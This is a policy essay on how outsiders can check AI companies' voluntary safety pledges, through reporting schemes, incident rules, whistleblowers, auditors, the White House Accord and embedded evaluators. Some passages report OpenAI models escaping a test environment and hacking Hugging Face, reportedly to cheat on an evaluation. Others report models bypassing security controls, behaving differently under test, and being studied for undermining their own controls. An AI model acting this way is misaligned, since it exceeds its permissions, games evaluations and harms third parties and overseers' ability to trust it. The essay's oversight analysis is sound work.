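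A company can also rewrite the whole promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five from 2026. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, it cited competition, but it also said that its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, that politicians had become less interested in regulation, and that some of the planned safeguards were probably impossible for any company acting alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

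According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens, and a pledge to pause exists for much the same reason.

GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first and then came to see it more favourably. They think a company should admit its constraints instead of leaving in place a promise it won't keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their promises without offering anything in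 return. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

In return, Anthropic offered, among other things, a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anyone can check whether a report is late. The company thus replaced an important promise that was hard to verify with one that is easy to verify but demands much less. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and the institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

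### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

A checkable pledge needs a named actor, a specific action, a deadline, evidence that would show whether the company has acted, and a rule for amendments. Many existing clauses have one or two of these. Amazon, for instance, promises in its framework that if a model crosses one of its critical capability thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

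This clause has an actor, though a loosely defined one, and it is clear what sets the duty in motion. But Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate, there is no date by which they must be in place, and the public has no way of knowing whether the team has done anything. The framework also contains conditions for halting a release, so this sentence isn't Amazon's whole policy. As a promise that somebody else could enforce, it might read like this:

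> If a scheduled evaluation shows that a new model has reached a threshold in Annex A, or cannot rule this out within 30 days, the senior vice president for model development will withhold the model from customers. Amazon may release the model only when every safeguard that Annex A lists for that threshold is working and an outside team has failed to defeat them in 20 working days of testing. Amazon will publish the date and result of the evaluation within 30 days of completing it, and the outside team's conclusion before any release. Amazon may amend this clause or Annex A only by publishing the old and new wording, with reasons, 90 days in advance. No amendment applies to a model whose evaluation has already begun.

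The periods are only illustrative. Amazon already sends the results of these evaluations to the senior vice president in charge of the development team, among others, so the new clause gives a duty to someone who has the relevant information. "Withhold" replaces "apply appropriate safeguards" because outsiders can usually tell whether a company has released a model. The annex would have to describe each threshold as a result on a particular test, or the terms would still be vague.

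The words "cannot rule this out" address the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. Anthropic says that when its own tests were unclear, it cautiously added the safeguards. If the pledge required this, a company would gain less from an inconclusive test, or from declining to declare that a model had reached a threshold. However, some harmless models would be delayed.

Amazon would break the promise if it did not publish a result within 30 days of completing an evaluation, whatever the model could do. It could leave out details that might help an attacker, since the date and a short statement of the result would be enough to show whether it had kept the promise.

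The amendment rule lets a company revise its pledge as it learns, and gives customers, governments and rivals time to object. Its last sentence stops a company from moving a threshold after a model has crossed it. Under such a rule, xAI could still have removed its thresholds in August 2025, but the change would not have applied to Grok 4. Anthropic already does some of this. Its policy page offers marked-up comparisons for several amendments, although it lists none for the version that dropped the pause.

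The rewritten clause doesn't solve the problem of a rival that refuses to wait. If Amazon insisted on an exception for that case, it could make the exception checkable too. The duty to withhold a model might lapse only when a named outside body, rather than Amazon, confirmed that a competitor had released a comparable model without equivalent safeguards.

Precise terms have problems too. A company could define a threshold exactly and still set it far too high, a fault that Stelling and colleagues admit their criteria can't detect. Companies would probably also be slower to sign. A summit host may have to choose between twenty signatures on a loose text and perhaps six on a strict one, and twenty would look better to the public. Even the strict version relies on Amazon to run the evaluation properly and report the result truthfully.

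## Reporting by companies and by their staff

Anyone checking a pledge usually has to start with what the company reports about itself. Somebody sets the questions, the company answers, and customers, rivals and governments can read the answers. This is cheap and can reveal facts that only the company knows, such as who inside it has the power to stop a release. A report should raise p, the chance that someone notices a broken promise and can prove it, but only if someone is likely to discover a false or missing answer.

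### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The main international scheme of this kind came from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and in December its technology ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code encourages 11 actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-made content. In March 2024 the G7 promised to develop a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, wrote a questionnaire for this purpose and launched it in Paris in February 2025.

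The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about those systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI content, what safety research it funds, and how it tries to benefit society. An organisation could answer at any length, for a single model or for the whole company.

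The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They then publish the report in full under the organisation's name.

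The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. It may ask for unpublished supporting information, but it doesn't assess the substance of a report.

The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants if the organisation gave information it did not believe, acted inconsistently with its report or failed to report for over a year. The Seoul commitments have no such penalty for a false answer. However, the organisation would lose only its listing and the use of a brand. The rules also make nobody responsible for looking for false answers, so an employee, a journalist or a rival would probably have to bring the evidence.

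### Who has reported

The OECD's list contains 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 published in 2026, up to late November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

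France accounts for the whole increase. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched a simpler second version of the questionnaire in Paris that May. Many of the new French participants have little to do with frontier AI (RATP, for example, runs the Paris metro), and a South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also reported twice. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have not reported, and neither has any Chinese company.

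When the OECD (2026) launched the second version, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. By late November fewer than half had done so, and Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had not. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. It first set a deadline of 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* now gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027. Amazon and SoftBank are in a weaker position than Mistral, because both last reported in 2025, more than a year earlier.

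Infosys, from India, is the only participant from the Global South, partly because of the eligibility rules. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 countries whose governments supported the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not take part, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The two Emirati companies that signed the Seoul commitments therefore could not answer the questionnaire.

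### What the answers contain

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. They also surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

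The questions were part of the problem, because many covered whether an organisation did something but not how. An organisation could also mark a question "not applicable" and still count as having answered it. Some had good reason to do this. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, for example, skipped several sections because it did not deploy advanced AI.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages; Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. Length is a poor guide to candour, because some companies mostly linked to documents they had already published. Linking saves work, but a company can edit a linked page later, which makes it hard to tell what it was promising when it filed the report. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the companies under the closest public scrutiny, which were best able to answer in detail, may have given less detail than others.

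Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since taken a job at Amazon's cloud business. The findings are critical enough that these ties don't seem to have softened them much.

The OECD was more positive about the first 20 reports. In its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that preparing the report had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is a real gain if true, but it is based on the companies' own accounts and doesn't help outsiders check whether a company has kept a particular promise.

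The second version combines tick-boxes with written explanations, so that readers can count who claims to do what. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* used this format to examine 31 reports from 2026. Of the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach as well as the model itself. These are counts of claims, and a company that ticks a box may do the work badly. Still, customers of the six organisations that reported no specific practices for identifying the risks now know to ask about them.

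### Good prose and false statements

An obvious objection to this kind of reporting is that it rewards the companies that write best. A company with a large policy department can produce an impressive report on mediocre practices, while a careful company with three engineers and no lawyer may look careless. A company that admits to a failed safety test may look worse than one that doesn't mention its tests. Participants in the first round raised this last point when they opposed any ranking of the reports, which they thought "could penalise honesty". They had an interest in avoiding comparison, but they were probably right that a ranking would give companies a reason to hide failed tests.

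Supporters can reply that written answers leave a lasting record. Journalists can compare a company's answers with its conduct, and readers can compare them with the next year's answers to see what the company has dropped. In some places, a false answer is also a legal risk. California's AI safety law, for instance, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false and misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

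This reply works much better for some statements than for others. Compare two imaginary answers to a question about red-teaming:

> We regularly test our models with leading outside experts and take their findings seriously.

> Two outside teams tested the model for 30 working days between March and May 2026. One defeated our biological weapons safeguards four times. We fixed three of the faults before release.

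The first answer would be very hard to prove false, whatever the company had done. The second contains at least five facts that a former employee or one of the outside teams could contradict. It also makes the company look worse, so few companies would volunteer it. The threat of liability discourages them further, because a cautious lawyer would advise giving the first answer.

The questions therefore matter more than the companies' good intentions. If the OECD asked for the number of days of outside testing and the number of faults still open at release, a vague answer would look like a refusal. Bogen and colleagues propose similar but milder follow-up questions, such as who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations and whether safety teams are independent of product teams. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. More demanding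 questions might drive some participants away. Losing a few consultancies would be worthwhile if OpenAI and Microsoft gave specific answers, but those two companies might also leave.

### Reporting when something goes wrong

An annual report is of little use to people who need to know about a dangerous failure within days. Incident reporting requires a company to notify someone soon after a specified kind of event. Because the company has to describe a specific event, it has less room for flattering prose than in an annual report, though it can more easily argue that the event didn't have to be reported.

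OpenAI's accident in July 2026 showed how much depends on that definition. Two of its models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

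The California law generally covers loss of control that leads to injury or damage. This threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it also leaves out near misses, which can reveal a danger before it causes harm. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the company later notified 100 third parties about misbehaviour by its models, using a broader test that included any case in which a model had bypassed someone else's security controls. A company that can apply this test on its own initiative could presumably apply it under a pledge.

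In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring for such events while companies train and evaluate their models. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI by hindering smaller competitors. Even so, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms, and recommended wider incident reporting.

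Reporting deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a company seldom understands an incident on the first day. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets out a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Staged reporting seems better suited to AI, because finding out why a model did something may take months. It also lets officials notice at each due date if a company has stopped reporting.

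It is hard to decide who should see incident reports. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, offers a portal through which developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to describe their mistakes, and it keeps details of security flaws away from people who might exploit them. But customers can't identify a careless company from an anonymised summary, so the company loses no business. A compromise would be to keep the technical details confidential but publish the company's name and a short account of the incident once the company has fixed the fault.

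Secrecy is a particular problem across borders. OpenAI's models also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia, and an anonymised summary from California's government a year later would be of little use to an Australian minister. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria that any country can use to describe an incident, so officials in different countries can at least compare cases. But the framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, so a government without its own reporting law would still depend on the company's goodwill or on another government's willingness to share.

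### What staff can reveal

Some broken promises produce no incident, and only the staff know about them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

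The promise set no annual amount, so OpenAI could have argued that it meant to spend most of the total in later years. But it disbanded the team that same month. Outsiders could not have discovered the shortfall from anything OpenAI had published, and if asked whether it invested in safety research, the company could truthfully have answered yes.

Unlike Leike, many of his former colleagues had reason to keep quiet. Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company), and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then apologised, dropped the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Such terms are especially damaging to monitoring because they discourage people who have just left from speaking, when they know a great deal and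 no longer fear dismissal. Companies could easily pledge not to use such terms, and anyone shown an exit agreement could check whether the company had kept that promise.

Current employees also need protection from dismissal. According to the National Law Review, California's law bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks or legal violations, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their lawyers' fees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who saw a falsified test result might not qualify.

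Protection elsewhere is patchy. American securities law covers employees who report that a company has misled its investors, which would include only some false safety claims. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would protect staff throughout the United States who report serious dangers from AI, even where no law has been broken. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act from August 2026. This covers reports of a broken pledge only where the law already requires what the company promised. An employee in San Francisco who reported a breach to Brussels would probably still have to rely on American law if her employer fired her.

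Staff can have few safe ways to share information outside their company. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact with two such organisations, METR and Redwood Research, during the review of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

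Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it was punishing candour or enforcing a reasonable rule without knowing what they shared. Companies do have secrets worth protecting. However, California's law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to outside evaluators, so an employee who thinks an evaluator has received a misleading account may have no protected way to correct it directly. Companies that invite evaluators in could solve this by giving named staff written permission to answer the evaluators' questions without a manager's approval for each answer.

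## Outside auditors and government testers

An external auditor is a person or organization outside a company that checks its conduct against stated criteria. Most of those now examining AI companies do so at the company's invitation, and even evaluators who can talk freely to staff depend on the company for most of what they learn. External auditors can still make a broken promise easier to detect and prove, but how much they help depends on how much of the audit the company controls.

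### Who controls each step

An audit has six steps. Somebody sets the criteria, the company gives the auditor access to people, documents and models, the auditor runs tests and writes up the findings, somebody decides what to publish, and somebody later checks whether the company has fixed the faults. A company can undermine an honest audit at almost any step. For instance, it can set criteria that it already meets, or let the auditor test everything and then keep the report secret.

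METR's May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic report shows how a company and an outside reviewer can divide control. Anthropic had published the report, on the risks of its models, in February, and METR examined the section on models that automate AI research. Anthropic wrote that section, so it chose the claims that METR would check. It also supplied much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR chose the questions and reached its own conclusions, and it tried to mark where these relied on evidence that the public can't see.

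METR (2026) was unusually open in its follow-up, publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR wrote the updated review expecting changes to Anthropic's public report, and promised to publish another if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. Readers could therefore compare METR's opinions at each stage, although METR could not make Anthropic change anything.

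The timing of access matters too. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, a model with aims its developers did not intend could do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and outsiders cannot discover these risks by testing the model alone. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

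Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its main example is strong. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final checkpoint, so no test of the finished model could have caught it.

METR had already tried a broader kind of assessment. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model produces before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies removed no information important to its conclusions.

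Other auditors could easily copy that statement. Readers can't see redacted material, but the auditor can tell them whether it would have changed their minds. The statement is useful only if the auditor would have been free to write the opposite.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise to hire auditors came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The idea for the accord came from Meta, one of the companies that signed it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, reported that the accord grew out of a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner.

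Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and circulated a draft, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang helped gather support among the other executives. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, a week after the dinner.

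Six companies signed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* names Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, as well as Zuckerberg and Huang. In December the White House listed SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. The accord therefore does not require two large competitors to hire an auditor, which gives the signatories an excuse if audits turn out to be slow or expensive.

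The accord has what its text calls four layers of controls and audits. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
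3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

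This goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking their work. But "operating as intended" is a weak criterion. A company might intend its monitoring to cover only the models it sells, not those its own researchers use. An auditor could then truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended while a dangerous internal model runs unmonitored.

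Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported that he preferred to let the companies police themselves, partly because he thought it would be very hard for outsiders to inspect such complex models. He was right about the difficulty, but the accord relies on outside auditors to inspect them.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, described the accord as a start, whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went further and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

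Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It started work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord names no penalty, although the warning sounds like a threat of sanctions.

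According to Stan, it also had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published these dates:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
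| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name and a copy of its roadmap, and a company that has neither will have missed the deadline. The commitment to a board review is weaker because the companies only "will aim" to hold the review, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

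The pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan points out, none of the five deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work. A company could therefore meet them all without an auditor having tested any of its controls. The deadlines also come in an odd order, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If its board committee meets by the end of January, the directors may have no audit to read.

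The companies keep control of most of the steps:

| Step | Who controls it under the accord |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The companies, through their own minimum standards |
| Access | The company, since the clause on auditors sets no terms |
| Tests | The auditor, within whatever access the company gives |
| Findings | The auditor |
| Publication | Nobody in particular; the auditor reports to the board committee |
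| Follow-up | The board committee |

A company could fill these gaps itself by signing a generous contract with its auditor. Two of the six had negotiated such terms before the December meeting, with quite different results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, alongside the people who train and test its models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

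Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison accurately describes where they work and what they can see. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR is a nonprofit working at Anthropic by invitation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access as well. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

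Both pilots are fairly narrow in scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They are examining whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

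MPR News reported that these terms appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of keeping its promises under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. If he is right on both points, the accord requires much less than Altman had already promised in public.

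A narrow scope has advantages. Apollo's four questions are specific enough that readers will be able to tell whether it has answered them, whereas six people with access to all of a large company could spend months reading documents. A narrow scope also limits how many outsiders know a company's secrets. But a team reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests is unlikely to find out what happens in a department that doesn't run any, and a company that suspects a problem could set a scope that excludes it.

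Redactions are harder to object to in principle, because a full account of how a model defeated a safeguard could help an attacker. But a company can also call anything embarrassing "confidential". Apollo protected itself against this by negotiating the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI kept Apollo's evaluators away from a particular system, Apollo should be able to say so publicly, even if it couldn't describe the system.

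A company can reasonably ask an evaluator to delay publishing a report for two weeks while it fixes a security flaw. A delay is much less reasonable if the report comes out after the company has released the model and customers have built products around it. Contracts could set a maximum delay and let the evaluator announce immediately that a report exists.

A company that gives up a formal veto still has some influence. The Apollo and Transluce pilots will end within months, and OpenAI will presumably decide whether to invite the two organisations back. Both need access to frontier models for their work, so they have a reason to avoid annoying the few companies that can provide it. METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest,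 but METR also values access, which Anthropic can withdraw.

Familiarity could have a similar effect. Before the pilot, Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies of deceptive models. That work gave Apollo's staff knowledge that a newcomer would take months to acquire, but they may find it awkward to write a damning report about their co-authors. OpenAI's procedures include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help if the company applies them strictly.

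### Government testers

A government body doesn't depend on fees from AI companies, and it may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no private evaluator is allowed to know. The UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at first had trouble getting the access companies had promised at Bletchley Park. By the end of 2024, it and its American counterpart had tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The American body, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

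This kind of testing can find serious faults. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American centre found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

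OpenAI reported this success itself, and it had good reason to fix these faults before criminals found them. The results are weaker evidence of what would happen if a test showed that a company should postpone a profitable model, and neither body has the power to order a delay.

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. Seventeen months later, on 2 June 2026, he signed an order setting up a further review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as "a full circle", although the new review is voluntary.

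Under the new order, developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The White House emphasised that it was not overseeing all new models (O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026)). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

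A voluntary review can still put a company under pressure when the government has other powers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, told O'Brien that he approved of the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) recounts that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

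That action did not enforce the voluntary review, and Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Still, other developers could reasonably have concluded that refusing a request from the same government was unwise. Such pressure might make companies more cooperative, but they can't tell in advance which conduct will bring a penalty.

BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, distinguishes between review and accountability. A review lets officials and companies exchange information. Accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to judge whether a company has done what it promised. The organisation has an interest in recommending self-regulation, but the distinction is sound, because officials could spend 30 days with a model without asking whether the company had followed its published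 safety framework.

Other countries can rely only partly on American testing. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so a minister in Brazil might doubt that it would disclose a weakness it could exploit. Few governments have the staff to repeat the tests.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI auditing is too new for anyone to have measured how much it matters who hires the auditor, but economists have measured this for pollution audits. Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years.

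Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. They then changed four things for the first group:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random, so that plants could no longer choose;
- they paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate;
- they sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
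- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the difference was due more to their incentives than to their characters.

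The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is a modest improvement, since a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits or penalties.

The particulate figures allow a rough estimate of how much honest auditing matters in the keep-or-break condition. If every violation that the old auditors reported was real, they caught 7 out of 59, or about 12%. At that rate, a plant would have reason to stop polluting only if it lost more than eight times its gain when caught. If the 80% reduction in false reports applied equally to these readings, auditors would catch about 82%, and a loss of around 1.2 times the gain would be enough.

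The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the main comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without engineers to repeat the measurements, so a government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't expect the same result.

### What carries over to AI

The signatories of the White House Accord are about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's plants did. The conflict of interest may be worse in AI because there are so few clients. A pollution auditor who lost one plant could seek work at hundreds of others, but an evaluator that offended two or three frontier developers might have no clients left.

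Much of the Gujarat system would be easy to copy. Each of the six companies could pay a fixed sum into a common fund, and a body they didn't control could use it to assign and pay the auditors. A second team could repeat, say, one in five of the tests, chosen at random after the first team had submitted its results. If companies published their scores, outsiders could also check whether an implausible number fell just short of a threshold, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

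Assigning auditors at random would be harder. The four organisations working with OpenAI, including METR, which also works with Anthropic, have different specialities, so a lottery might send an expert on models' inner workings to examine a company's security procedures. Companies would also object to giving a stranger access to secrets worth billions of dollars. As a compromise, each company could strike one or two names from a list of qualified auditors, and the auditors could rotate every couple of years.

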